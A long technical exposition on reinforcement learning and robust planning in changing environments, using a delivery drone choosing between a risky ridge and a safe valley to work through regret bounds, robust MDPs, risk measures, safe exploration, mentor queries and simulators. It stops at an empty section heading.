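Theorists measure learning in a changing environment by dynamic regret, which compares the learner's reward with a reference that changes with the environment. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) defines the reference at time t as the best average reward achievable if the environment stopped changing at that moment. It measures the amount of change by a variation budget B, which adds up, over all time steps, the largest change in any expected reward and the largest change in any transition distribution.

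Cheung and colleagues show that running the optimistic algorithm UCRL2 on a sliding window can fail, because the model estimated from the window may have a diameter as large as the window, even if travel between states is always easy in reality. Suppose there are two routes between two airfields, and at any time one is open and the other blocked. If the learner happens to try each route only while it is blocked, its records will describe an environment that never existed, in which the second airfield is almost unreachable.

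Their remedy is to enlarge the set of models that the learner considers possible, so that it includes some in which travel is easier than the records suggest. With S states, A actions per state and a largest diameter of D, the dynamic regret after T steps is then at most of the order of

D · B^(1/4) · S^(2/3) · A^(1/2) · T^(3/4)

apart from logarithms. A second algorithm achieves the same bound without knowing B in advance.

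The average loss per step tends to zero if the total amount of change, B, stays fixed, but not if the environment keeps drifting at a steady rate, because B then grows in proportion to T. By this bound, halving the loss requires the drift to be 16 times slower. For tasks that restart after H steps, *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) cites a bound that grows with B^(1/3) and T^(2/3), so the drift need only be eight times slower, as in the window calculation.

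When changes are abrupt, the number of changes N matters rather than their size. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that every algorithm has dynamic regret of at least order √(SAH³NT) over T episodes in some environments, and that their method matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of changes therefore doubles the lower bound. Their upper bound requires changes to be far enough apart for the detector to collect data between them. The tests with 659 changes mostly violated this condition, but the method still did well.

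These bounds are too loose to certify an operation. In the version of the delivery problem where the operator replaces crashed aircraft, if the ridge risk stays near 0.01 but changes by 0.0001 per trip, the diameter is about 100. Even without its constants and logarithms, Cheung and colleagues' bound on the average loss is then about 30 per trip, while the largest possible loss is 1.

They also exclude permanent crashes. Cheung and colleagues assume that the MDP is communicating at every moment, with a limit on its diameter. Under that assumption, their widened set of models makes sense because being too optimistic about reaching a state leads at most to a detour. For an aircraft, the same optimism could mean overestimating the chance of getting out of a dangerous state. The bounds of Gerogiannis and colleagues rely on fresh starts, so a crash ruins at most the rest of one episode. These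 bounds also require random actions to reach every state often enough to reveal a change there, which for an aircraft would include the states just before a crash.

Ornik and Topcu's convergence result applies only if the environment eventually stops changing. Like the Q-learning theorem, it also requires the learner to keep trying the action in question indefinitely, so it does not cover flights over a deadly ridge.

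### Recomputing the plan

Even with a perfect description of the change, the aircraft has to work out a new plan. Papadimitriou and Peng study the smallest possible change, in which some probability shifts from one outcome to another for a single action in a single state. They prove that, in the worst case, the time needed per change to keep the value of the starting state up to date grows nearly in proportion to the number of states times actions times steps. A faster method could not even reliably tell whether the best policy earns a quarter of the maximum reward or a hundredth. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture about how hard certain logic puzzles are.

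Starting from scratch takes about as long as updating, so Papadimitriou and Peng suggest that restarting may be preferable. Adding a new action is much easier, because the time required depends only on the number of steps and the desired accuracy. An aircraft could therefore add a newly opened emergency landing site to its plan quickly, but could need much longer to account for a change in the wind over an existing route.

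This is a worst-case result, and most changes to a real flight plan affect only nearby states. But the ACAS X table took about ten minutes to compute in 2012, and the encounters it handles last less than a minute. If the other aircraft started behaving in an unforeseen way, the system could not recompute the full table before the encounter ended.

One way around this is to plan only from the aircraft's present state. Monte Carlo tree search simulates possible futures from that state, concentrates on the promising ones, and can return the best action found so far whenever time runs out. *Adaptive Decision-Making in Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Luo, 2024) combines this search with a second, very conservative controller that flies the aircraft when conditions have changed and the model is out of date. That controller has to be safe in conditions nobody has measured yet. A later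 version drops that requirement and instead responds to a change by starting with a search that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. It returns to the ordinary search only for actions that it has tried often enough and whose results are fairly predictable.

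## Can the aircraft plan for the worst case instead?

An aircraft that can't measure the risk on the ridge can still plan for a range of possible risks. Robust dynamic programming replaces the single transition model with an ambiguity set, the set of models the planner treats as possible. It then looks for the policy with the highest value under the worst model in that set.

In *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019) credit Iyengar (2005) with introducing the framework. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) published a similar theory the same year in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. They developed it because optimal policies can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, which are often hard to estimate.

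### The robust Bellman equation

The method treats planning as a game. The planner picks an action, and an imaginary adversary then picks the worst model in the ambiguity set U(s, a) for that state and action:

V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Taking the minimum over models preserves the contraction that makes ordinary discounted values unique. The robust equation therefore also has a single solution, and value iteration finds it even if the problem contains a trap.

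Suppose the delivery operator knows only that the risk on the ridge lies between 0.001 and 0.01. A higher risk lowers the ridge's value, so the adversary picks 0.01. Always taking the ridge is then worth 497, and always taking the valley is worth 800. Taking the ridge once and the valley from then on is worth 0.99 × (10 + 792) ≈ 794, which is also less than 800, so the planner stays in the valley. This choice is worth 109 less than always taking the ridge if the weather turns out to be calm, with a risk of 0.001, and 303 more if the risk is 0.01.

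The planner decides this without flying the ridge, so it avoids the problem of a learner that has to crash to discover a trap. But it also never collects evidence that the ridge is safe.

### Risks that move within the set

This guarantee holds even if the risk varies from trip to trip, as long as it stays within the set. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui compare an adversary that must choose one model for the whole operation with one that may choose a new model at every step. Over a fixed number of steps, the adversary that can switch does at least as much damage. In an endless discounted problem, switching gives it no advantage, because using the same model forever is one of its best strategies. With discounting, the difference over N steps shrinks towards zero in proportion to γᴺ, where γ is the discount factor.

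Robust dynamic programming replaces stationarity with the weaker assumption that the true model can change but stays within a fixed ambiguity set, the set of models considered possible. This assumption is much more realistic for wind that rises and falls within known limits.

Estimating the set from data may still depend on stationarity. Nilim and El Ghaoui acknowledge that estimating a meaningful set is difficult when the probabilities change over time. They therefore build the set as if the probabilities were fixed, then plan against an adversary that can vary them. If last year's flights all took place in calm weather, their data can produce a set too narrow to cover next winter's wind.

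### Why the adversary's choices must be independent

The calculation also depends on rectangularity. An ambiguity set is rectangular if the adversary's choice of model for one state and action does not restrict its choice for any other. The planner can then solve a small minimisation problem for each state and action separately, using future values it has already calculated. If the choices were linked, the adversary's best choice now could depend on its later choices, and working backwards one step at a time would no longer be enough.

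Under rectangularity, the extra computation is small. Nilim and El Ghaoui describe sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which a simple search solves each minimisation. Over a fixed number of steps, the total work exceeds that of ordinary dynamic programming by only a logarithmic factor.

But rectangularity also lets the adversary combine conditions that never occur together. Suppose a ridge trip has an outbound and a return leg, each with a crash risk of 0.0005 in still air. A steady west wind adds 0.001 to the risk on the outbound leg, while a steady east wind adds the same on the return leg. The operator doesn't know which wind will prevail, but the total risk is 0.002 per trip either way, so the ridge is worth about 833 and beats the valley. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose a west wind on the way out and an east wind on the way back. The total risk becomes 0.003,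 the ridge appears to be worth only 769, and the planner takes the valley. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025) describes rectangularity as a simplifying but conservative assumption.

### Routing an aircraft around a storm

In *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong applied the method to air traffic delays. US storm forecasts of the time had a false-alarm rate of 75% and detected 28% of storms. Yet dispatchers treated predicted storm zones as closed, which often left usable airspace empty.

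In the simulation, an aircraft flies 360 nautical miles (about 670 km) at 480 knots. A zone that may contain a storm lies across the route, 160 miles from the start. It is 8 miles deep and extends 192 miles to each side. If there is a storm now, it will still be there 15 minutes later with probability 0.80. If there isn't, one appears within that time with probability 0.25. The aircraft receives a weather update every 15 minutes, and in the model the pilot knows for certain where storms are within 15 minutes' flight. The planner can therefore start on a more direct route and change course if the storm is there.

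Avoiding the zone completely makes the flight 51.5% longer. An ordinary MDP planner with exactly the right probabilities has an expected delay of 8.02%. If the probabilities are wrong, its delay is at least 25.1%.

The robust planner builds its ambiguity set from past counts, such as 80 storms out of 100 that lasted another 15 minutes. It keeps every probability that makes those counts reasonably likely. For these counts, Nilim and colleagues' formula allows any probability of persistence from about 0.69 to 0.89 at a 95% confidence level. They report that, with errors in the probabilities, the robust plan has "almost 10% less delay" than the ordinary one. This probably means percentage points, since they subtract percentages elsewhere. The robust calculation took 8.32 seconds, compared with 3.83 for the ordinary one.

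The result is encouraging, but it comes from one invented scenario, and the figures are reported without the size of the error in the probabilities. The pilot also always sees the storm in time, so a wrong probability can only delay the aircraft, whereas in the delivery problem it can lead to the loss of the aircraft. Computation also limits the method, because each additional storm doubles the number of weather states. Nilim and colleagues consider about ten storms manageable, and ten storms produce 1,024 states.

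### When change has a speed limit

With a fixed ambiguity set, the planner treats the worst weather as possible on the next trip. If it knows today's conditions and how quickly they can change, it can be less cautious about the near future. Lecarpentier and Rachelson assume that the planner has a correct model of the present, which they call a snapshot, but no forecast. They limit how far the transition probabilities and rewards can change per step, so the ambiguity set widens in proportion to how far ahead the planner looks.

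The algorithm, Risk-Averse Tree Search (RATS), builds a tree of possible futures. At each decision point, it chooses the best action on the assumption that as much probability as the limit allows shifts to the worst next state. After the aircraft takes one real step, RATS obtains a new snapshot and starts again. To keep the calculation manageable, RATS compares each future model only with the present one, so successive models in the tree may differ by more than the speed limit allows.

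In the delivery problem, suppose the risk on the ridge is 0.001 today and can rise by at most 0.0001 per trip. In the worst case, it reaches the break-even level of 0.0025 after 15 trips, so the aircraft can fly the ridge now and still move to the valley in time. This plan is worth about 809 in the worst case, slightly more than the valley. If the risk stays at 0.001 and the planner measures it correctly before every trip, the aircraft keeps flying the ridge and gets the full value of 909. It therefore avoids the loss of 109 that came from planning with the fixed set in calm weather.

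Because the benefit depends on those measurements, this approach suits dangers that follow from something measurable, such as wind speed. As with Ornik and Topcu's estimator, the speed limit has to come from earlier study.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS on a small grid with two goals, one to the left and a closer one to the right, and holes beside the paths to both. Moves were reliable at first, but one or both paths became slippery over time. A planner that treated the snapshot as permanent always went right. It did well when only the left path became slippery and badly when only the right one did. RATS always went left, and its average return varied less between the cases, but it was at a disadvantage when only the left path became slippery, because it had planned for a danger on the right that never came.

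RATS searched only six steps ahead in this test. Each step can multiply the number of branches by the number of states times the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, six steps can produce about 4 billion branches.

### Removing possibilities as data arrive

An ambiguity set can also shrink when observations rule out some of its models. Choi and Li simulated an uncrewed military aircraft that gathers information at a network of locations. Each location has one of three known types of threat. The type determines what the aircraft is likely to observe and how likely the threat is to detect it. Choi and Li call each detection an exposure. The aircraft alternates between sensing in one of four ways and moving to a neighbouring location.

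At first, the planner treats all three types as possible at every location. After each observation, it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule and removes any type whose probability has fallen below a threshold. If one type becomes probable enough, the planner keeps only that type. It then plans for the worst remaining type.

Choi and Li compared this planner with one that never removed a type and one that always trusted the most probable type. They ran each planner 100 times on a grid of 12 locations, first with bell-shaped distributions for the observations and then with less regular ones. The table gives the averages.

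| Planner | Exposures, first test (2,000 steps) | Total reward, first test | Exposures, second test (3,000 steps) | Total reward, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking set | 39 | 9,861 | 77 | 4,417 |
| Fixed set | 90 | 191 | 88 | −1,998 |
| Most probable type | 241 | −7,782 | 109 | −154 |

The planner with the fixed set was designed to be more cautious, but in the first test it was exposed more than twice as often as the one with the shrinking set. It always used the sensing method that was least bad across all three threat types. Once the other planner had identified a threat, it could use a method that was both more informative and safer against that threat. Choi and Li designed the threats so that identifying them would help the planner, and the size of the advantage depends on that design.

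The planner that treated the most probable type as the true one gathered the most information. Its total reward was low because of the penalties for exposure, so its ranking depends partly on how large Choi and Li made those penalties.

They also prove that if every location's true type is still in its set, the policy's expected reward under the true model is at least the worst-case value the planner calculated. This guarantee assumes the threats don't change while the policy is in use. It fails if the planner mistakenly removes a true type, and the planner can never put a type back.

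That last rule is dangerous for an aircraft in changing weather. Suppose an operator starts with equal confidence in ridge risks of 0.001 and 0.01, and removes a possibility once its probability falls below 5%. After about 330 safe ridge flights by other aircraft, it rules out 0.01. If the wind then rises permanently, the planner keeps choosing the ridge. A safer version would restore discarded possibilities when a change detector raises an alarm or the records become old.

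The experiments also leave out the hardest part of the delivery problem, which is that an aircraft can't learn from its own crash. The threat types affected only rewards, not transition probabilities, and an exposure didn't end the mission, so the aircraft could keep learning after dozens of exposures.

### Limiting the chance of a bad outcome

A designer may want to limit losses from bad luck even when the planner has the exact risk. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result in the worst few per cent of runs. In the 100-trip operation without discounting, the ridge at a risk of 0.001 earns about 951 on average, compared with 800 for the valley. But in the worst 5% of runs on the ridge, the aircraft crashes within roughly the first 51 trips and earns about 250 on average. If the planner must use one route throughout and maximises CVaR at 5%, it takes the valley unless the ridge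 risk is below about 0.0002.

CVaR has a close mathematical link to worst-case planning. At 5%, it equals the lowest expected reward that an adversary could produce by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 20. This may help explain why RATS had a higher CVaR at 5% than its competitors in every case that Lecarpentier and Rachelson report. One of those competitors had an exact model of how the environment would change, but it maximised expected reward.

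A chance constraint is easier to explain to an owner or regulator, because it sets a maximum probability for one event. If the delivery operator accepts at most a 5% chance of a crash over the 100 trips, the aircraft may fly the ridge up to 51 times, at a crash risk of 0.001 per flight. The best plan puts those flights last, so that a crash can't reduce the aircraft's income from the valley. This plan earns about 889 on average.

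That number of flights depends heavily on the assumed risk. At a risk of 0.01, the same 5% limit allows only five ridge flights. If the operator knows only that the risk lies between the two values, it has to use the higher one to be sure of meeting the limit. Chance constraints and CVaR therefore still need an ambiguity set when the probabilities are uncertain.

### How much caution is too much?

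A worst-case planner ignores how likely each model in its set is. If the operator is 99% sure the ridge risk is 0.001 and sees a 1% chance that it is 0.01, the ridge has an expected value of about 905. The worst-case planner still takes the valley, which has a value of 800.

Planning for the worst case can also sacrifice more value than it protects. If the range ends at 0.003 instead of 0.01, the ridge is worth 769 at worst, only 31 less than the valley. The planner still chooses the valley, giving up 109 in calm weather to avoid a possible loss of 31. An alternative is to choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the true risk. A planner using this rule would choose the ridge as long as the upper end of the range was below about 0.0045.

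Defenders of worst-case planning can reply that a badly chosen set causes much of the excess caution. In the delivery problem, only the upper end of the range matters, and the planner takes the ridge whenever that end is below 0.0025. Nilim and El Ghaoui similarly point out that sets giving each probability its own interval can describe statistical uncertainty poorly and lead to very conservative policies.

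This makes the choice of set crucial. The performance of the robust controller in the air-taxi simulation, for example, depended on which disturbances its engineers had chosen. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses past observations to construct a set that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and then finds the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set.

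The statistical answer is hard to apply to crashes because there is too little data. To show with 95% confidence that the ridge risk is below 0.0025, an operator needs about 1,200 flights without a crash, and the wind may change before the operator completes them.

### Changes outside the set, and states with no good action

The guarantee fails when the true model is outside the set. A planner that allows for ridge risks of up to 0.002 chooses the ridge and calculates a worst-case value of 833. If a new wind farm raises the risk to 0.02, the aircraft's expected reward falls to 329. A risk of 0.003, just outside the set, would reduce it only to 769, but the planner cannot bound the effect of a change that its designers didn't consider.

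Widening the set to cover everything doesn't solve the problem either. If the set allows for a guaranteed crash on each route, both routes have a worst-case value of 0, and the planner can't choose between them.

The same difficulty can arise in flight. Suppose a drone in rising wind can divert to either of two fields, but its ambiguity set includes a wind in which it can reach neither. Both choices then have a worst-case value of 0, even if the drone's best estimate is a 95% chance of reaching the nearer field and a 40% chance of reaching the farther one. A sensible planner would break the tie with the best estimate, though this would not guarantee a safe landing.

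Planning backwards can reduce the number of such emergencies. The robust Bellman equation gives low values to states in which every action could fail, so the planner avoids them while it still has an alternative with a better worst case. In practice, the drone turns for home earlier. If the set is so wide that every flight could end in such a state, and losing the drone is worse than leaving it idle, the planner keeps it on the ground.

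## Can the aircraft learn without risking a crash?

A worst-case planner that keeps its aircraft in the valley never learns whether the ridge is safe. Human pilots avoid this problem by choosing carefully what to try first. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice with a radio-controlled helicopter who lifts it barely off the ground, lands it immediately, and at first stays low enough that it would land safely if switched off.

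An algorithm can do something similar only if it has a source of information other than crashes, such as a map, a measurement of how close the aircraft is to its limits, a person who can answer questions, or a simulator.

### Keeping a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel allow the learner to explore only with δ-safe policies. A policy is δ-safe if, when the operator recalls the aircraft, some return policy brings it home with probability at least δ. This probability is averaged over the random recall time and the learner's belief about which transition model is correct, so a policy can be δ-safe even if it would be dangerous after an unusually late recall.

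In the delivery problem, suppose there is a 0.01 chance of recall before each trip. If the aircraft always takes the ridge and the crash risk is known to be 0.001, it is still in service at recall with probability

0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.91.

Always taking the ridge is therefore allowed at δ = 0.90 but not at δ = 0.98. If the operator thinks risks of 0.001 and 0.01 are equally likely, the probability falls to about 0.71.

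Moldovan and Abbeel reject three simpler definitions of safety. One would allow only a fixed list of safe states and actions, but safety can depend on how often the aircraft repeats an action. The aircraft has a 0.999 chance of returning if it makes a single ridge flight, and no chance if it repeats the flight without limit. A list would have to either ban the ridge or allow unlimited flights there.

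Another definition would require only that each possible model contain some way home. That definition fails in the earlier example of the drone with two landing fields, where one field is always open but the drone doesn't know which.

Replacing the learner's belief with a single average model can overstate the aircraft's chance of getting home. Suppose the only way home is through a mountain pass that is either always open or always closed, with equal probability. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, so an aircraft that keeps trying is certain to get home eventually. Its real chance is 0.5 however often it tries, because a closed pass stays closed.

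### Why the exact test is hard

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that applying their definition exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They prove this by turning 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a journey. The puzzle is to decide whether all the clauses in a list can hold at once, where each clause contains three statements and holds if at least one of them is true.

In the journey, each clause becomes a stage with three possible ways through, and each way is open only if its statement is true. The traveller doesn't know which statements are true and treats every combination as possible. A traveller who goes to the far end and waits there for the recall has some chance of getting home only if at least one combination opens a way through every stage. Any such combination solves the puzzle, so a fast test for safety would quickly solve every puzzle of this kind.

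Their practical method uses a stricter condition that is easier to check, in two steps. The first step finds the best return policy in the average model, but subtracts a penalty for every move whose outcome is uncertain. For a move that either always works or never does, and works with probability p according to the learner's belief, the penalty is 2p(1−p). In the mountain pass example, the estimated chance v of getting home then satisfies

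v = p + (1−p)v − 2p(1−p),

which gives v = 2p − 1. At p = 0.9 the estimate is 0.8, and at p = 0.5 it is 0. In this example, the method doubles the probability of failure. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the estimate is never too high in general, though it may rule out policies that are actually safe.

The second step is to find the outbound policy that gathers the most information while keeping the estimated chance of return at or above δ. Standard linear programming can solve both steps. After every move, the program updates its belief and repeats both steps.

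### A simulated rover on Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover started with a height map based on satellite data and measured the ground around it more accurately as it moved. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could get trapped in a crater. The table shows how much the rover reduced the uncertainty of its map, measured as entropy, over 15,000 steps.

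| Safety level | Reduction in map uncertainty | Average planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied a 0.98 limit to the average model did just as badly, which supports the objection to that definition. Among the constrained rovers, those that accepted more risk learned more. But each figure comes from one area of terrain. An aircraft operator also could hardly accept the 30% chance of being unable to return that δ = 0.70 allows.

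The guarantee also covers only one plan at a time, because the published algorithm treats the rover's current position as home whenever it replans. If the rover took the full 2% risk allowed at every step, its chance of being able to retrace its whole route would fall to about half after 34 steps.

The rover also had the advantage of seeing a steep slope before driving down it, while a delivery aircraft can't detect a crash risk of 0.01 from a distance.

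### Learning from safety margins

However, an aircraft can often measure how close it is to its limits and use a Gaussian process to estimate its margin where it hasn't flown. A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function that uses measurements to calculate a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every point x. The designer chooses how similar the values at neighbouring points should be, so the estimates are most certain near earlier measurements.

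*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) traces a series of methods that build on this idea. SafeOpt, published in 2015, starts with a few choices known to be safe. It tries a new choice only if a cautious lower bound on the safety margin, such as μ(x) − 2σ(x), is above the limit. Among the choices that pass, it considers those that might be the best or might show that further choices are safe, and picks the one whose outcome is most uncertain.

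Suppose the delivery operator measures the aircraft's spare thrust in gusts on different tracks near the ridge. On a track 600 metres from the crest, the lower bound on spare thrust is 12% of full thrust. If spare thrust can fall by at most 4 percentage points per 100 metres, every track up to 300 metres closer to the crest is safe. The aircraft then flies the closest of these, 300 metres from the crest, and finds a lower bound of 6%, so tracks up to 150 metres closer are also safe. It can approach the ridge this way while flying only tracks it has already shown to be safe.

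Every flight now produces a useful measurement, whereas learning from crash records would take hundreds of flights. But the method protects only against dangers that reduce the measured margin. A software fault that shuts down the motors would not reduce the spare thrust beforehand, so there would be no warning.

An aircraft can also have plenty of spare thrust on a track that leads into a canyon too narrow to turn round in. Turchetta and colleagues therefore count a choice as safe only if there is a safe path to it and back, much as Moldovan and Abbeel do. Their algorithm, GoOSE, works with an ordinary learner that ignores safety. When the learner picks a choice not yet known to be safe, GoOSE gathers evidence about that choice instead of mapping the whole boundary of the safe region. It guarantees with high probability that every choice it tries is safe, but for sequences of decisions this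 guarantee assumes that actions have predictable outcomes.

### Tests on small drones

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) applied a modified SafeOpt to a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor drone. The algorithm tuned two gains, which determined how strongly the drone responded to its position error and its speed. It started with gains that kept the drone stable but performed poorly. In each five-second trial, the drone had to move one metre sideways.

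After 30 trials, the algorithm had found gains that gave a smooth, fast response, without trying any setting below the safety threshold. An ordinary optimiser would have started with the setting it knew least about, and that setting made the drone unstable. Overhead cameras measured the drone's motion, and separate controllers handled its other directions and its heading. The experiment is good evidence that the method can prevent crashes during tuning, but it covered only one task.

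Scaling up from two gains is difficult. Berkenkamp and colleagues divided each gain into 100 values, giving 10,000 combinations. The quadrotor model in *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees* (2026) has 12 inputs, which would give 10²⁴ combinations at the same resolution. Methods that don't list every combination still need enough data to make reliable predictions throughout the region where the aircraft will fly.

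Later methods often use model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and then plans again. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) combines this with Gaussian processes to explore unknown surroundings. In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025), Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues argue that earlier combinations of the two either used approximations without guarantees or were too cautious to be useful. They tested their alternative on two numerical examples.

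In *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026), the controller steers towards states where its model is most uncertain, while staying within its safety constraints. The safety guarantee holds whether exploration resets the system after every step or continues from where the last step ended. The second case applies to an aircraft in flight. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) also reports simulations, with safety measured by the number of constraint violations and the smallest distance to a limit.

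Hardware tests remain modest. In *Gaussian Process Implicit Surfaces as Control Barrier Functions for Safe Robot Navigation* (2025), a 27-gram quadrotor had to avoid a chair. The drone was too small to carry a depth sensor, so the experimenters built a model of the chair beforehand. A ground station did the safety calculations during flight, and an external infrared system helped the drone track its position. The experiment tested whether the drone could stay safe around an obstacle modeled in advance, not whether it could explore an unknown one.

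### Asking a mentor

Safe exploration needs a safe place to start and a measurable margin. An aircraft that has neither can ask for help. Plaut and colleagues propose an algorithm that does this for their "Heaven or Hell" problem. It starts with no knowledge of the environment and can't return to the start after a mistake. At any step it can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the present state. The algorithm never observes rewards and learns only from these answers.

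It also relies on an assumption called local generalization. Using the mentor's action for one state in another adds risk of at most L times the distance between the two states, where L is a constant. The distance must reflect what matters for safety. Two airspeeds 1 m/s apart may require opposite actions if one is just above the stall and the other just below it, so the distance between them must be large.

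The proof starts with an easy problem and reaches the full one through three reductions. In the easy problem, the learner predicts the mentor's action at every step and then sees the right answer. If the mentor's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple class, the number of wrong predictions grows only about as fast as the logarithm of T, the number of steps. The rest of the argument gives only the powers of T, omitting constants and logarithms, for states described by n numbers.

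First, the learner queries at an average of only k randomly chosen steps, which multiplies the bound on wrong predictions by T/k. With k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), the bound is about T^(1/(2n+2)).

Next, the algorithm adds a check for unfamiliar states. It looks for an earlier state in which it asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose the action it now intends to take. If the nearest one is more than ε away, it asks again. A wrong prediction can then add a risk of at most Lε. With ε = T^(−2/(2n+2)), the total added risk is about

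T^(1/(2n+2)) × T^(−2/(2n+2)) = T^(−1/(2n+2)),

which tends to zero as T grows.

Finally, an irreversible mistake can affect every later step, so the lost reward can be about T times the added risk. This makes the regret relative to the mentor about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The number of questions has a bound with the same exponent. Both grow more slowly than T, so the average loss per step and the share of steps with questions tend to zero.

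### The price of dimension

With more than a few dimensions, the exponent is so close to 1 that this guarantee has little practical value. The table uses exactly T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) as the bound.

| Numbers describing the state | Exponent | Bound after a million steps, as a share of all steps | Steps before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 1 million |
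| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10²² |
| 12 | 25/26 | 59% | 10²⁶ |

With ten dimensions, the algorithm might ask for help on about half of the first million steps. At one step per second, that share would take about 300 trillion years to fall to 10%. The quadrotor model has 12 inputs, so the share would fall even more slowly.

The cause is the number of unfamiliar states. If only the wind speed matters, and winds within 1 m/s of each other count as similar, a few dozen questions cover every wind from 0 to 20 m/s. But ten variables with 20 levels each have about 10¹³ combinations. Plaut and colleagues find the same exponent in earlier work by Ortner and Ryabko, who assumed that every error was recoverable, so irreversible mistakes are not the cause.

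These are worst-case bounds, and a real aircraft visits only a small part of its possible states. Plaut and colleagues also expect that existing records could greatly reduce the number of questions. But they say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it must recognise unfamiliar states perfectly, which is an unsolved problem.

The mentor's policy must also come from a class that the algorithm can learn. Plaut and colleagues showed in their earlier paper that, without this condition, any algorithm that asks the mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one.

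### A mentor at the other end of a radio link

The theory assumes that the mentor answers before the algorithm has to act. That is realistic if the delivery aircraft asks a dispatcher before take-off whether to fly over the ridge, but less realistic in flight. The Mars rover that Moldovan and Abbeel used as their model could drive about 20 metres during its communication delay of 16.6 minutes. A drone flying at 15 m/s would cover about 15 km in that time. Aircraft links are much faster, but even if the link and the operator's decision together take only 10 seconds, the drone flies 150 metres before it gets an answer.

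The aircraft therefore has to ask while it can still safely wait for an answer. In the earlier headwind example, a drone 5 km from its base needed 1,000 seconds to get home. If it has 1,060 seconds of battery left, it can hold its position for at most 60 seconds before it must turn back. Asking is useful only if an answer is likely to arrive within that time, so the algorithm must test whether a state is recoverable as well as whether it is unfamiliar.

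A lost link violates the assumption. If the link works 99% of the time, independently of when the aircraft asks, the chance that 100 questions all get answers is 37%. Failures may also coincide with the need for help, for example if the ridge blocks the radio signal where the air is most turbulent. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available, but their guarantee doesn't cover this case. The designer has to give the aircraft a safe response for when no answer comes, such as switching to a backup controller.

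The guarantee also compares the aircraft only with its mentor, and a remote pilot who rarely flies may give poor advice in the unusual situations that prompt most of the questions. In the Air France accident, the autopilot handed control to a crew who didn't understand what the aircraft was doing.

### Practising in a simulator

The usual way to avoid these difficulties is to let the learner crash in a simulator. Resetting a simulator takes almost no effort, and the learner can try every action as often as it needs to. The stratospheric balloons and the racing drone both flew with policies trained this way.

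But a simulator contains only the risks that its designers put into it. If they set the crash risk on the ridge to 0.001, a million simulated ridge flights will let the learner estimate that setting to within about 0.00006, but will give it no information about the real ridge. If the real risk is 0.01, the learner still chooses the ridge and loses 303 in value compared with the valley, as a planner with an outdated model would.

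Designers can vary the simulator to expose the learner to many possible conditions. But if the ridge risk is 0.001 in some simulated operations and 0.01 in others, and the learner can't tell which, it faces the same choice as the earlier operator who was unsure between those two risks. It picks the ridge only if more than about 74% of the operations use the lower risk. The designer's choice of mixture therefore determines the route, even though nobody has learned anything about the real wind.

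A simulator can also check actions during a flight. In *UAV Cooperative Control with Stochastic Risk Models*, Geramifard, Redding and colleagues describe a system in which a learner suggests an action for a drone. The system simulates many futures that begin with that action and then follow a trusted planner's policy. If too many end in a forbidden state, such as running out of fuel, the drone follows the planner's advice instead. In simulated missions, this reduced risk by 8% and improved performance by up to 30%.

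The check is reliable only if its model is accurate. In an example in the same paper, wind pushes a drone off course on 30% of its moves. A planner whose model omits the wind completes the mission 29% of the time, compared with 80% for the best policy. A safety check that also omitted the wind would approve the planner's dangerous route. Moldovan and Abbeel criticise this kind of check for using a best estimate of the transition probabilities without allowing for errors in that estimate.

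Plaut and colleagues object to relying entirely on training in controlled settings because a sufficiently general system will eventually meet a situation its training didn't include, and may then behave unpredictably. This objection is weaker for an aircraft that flies one route in a narrow range of weather, since engineers can test much of that range. It is stronger for rare combinations, such as a damaged wing in icing conditions, because engineers may have no data to check the simulator against.

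Simulation is safest when used as a starting point for learning in flight. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest that even an inaccurate model could provide the first estimates for a Gaussian process, as long as the stated uncertainty is large enough to cover the model's errors. A simulator could estimate the spare thrust near the ridge, and cautious flights could then correct that estimate.

### When the safe region moves

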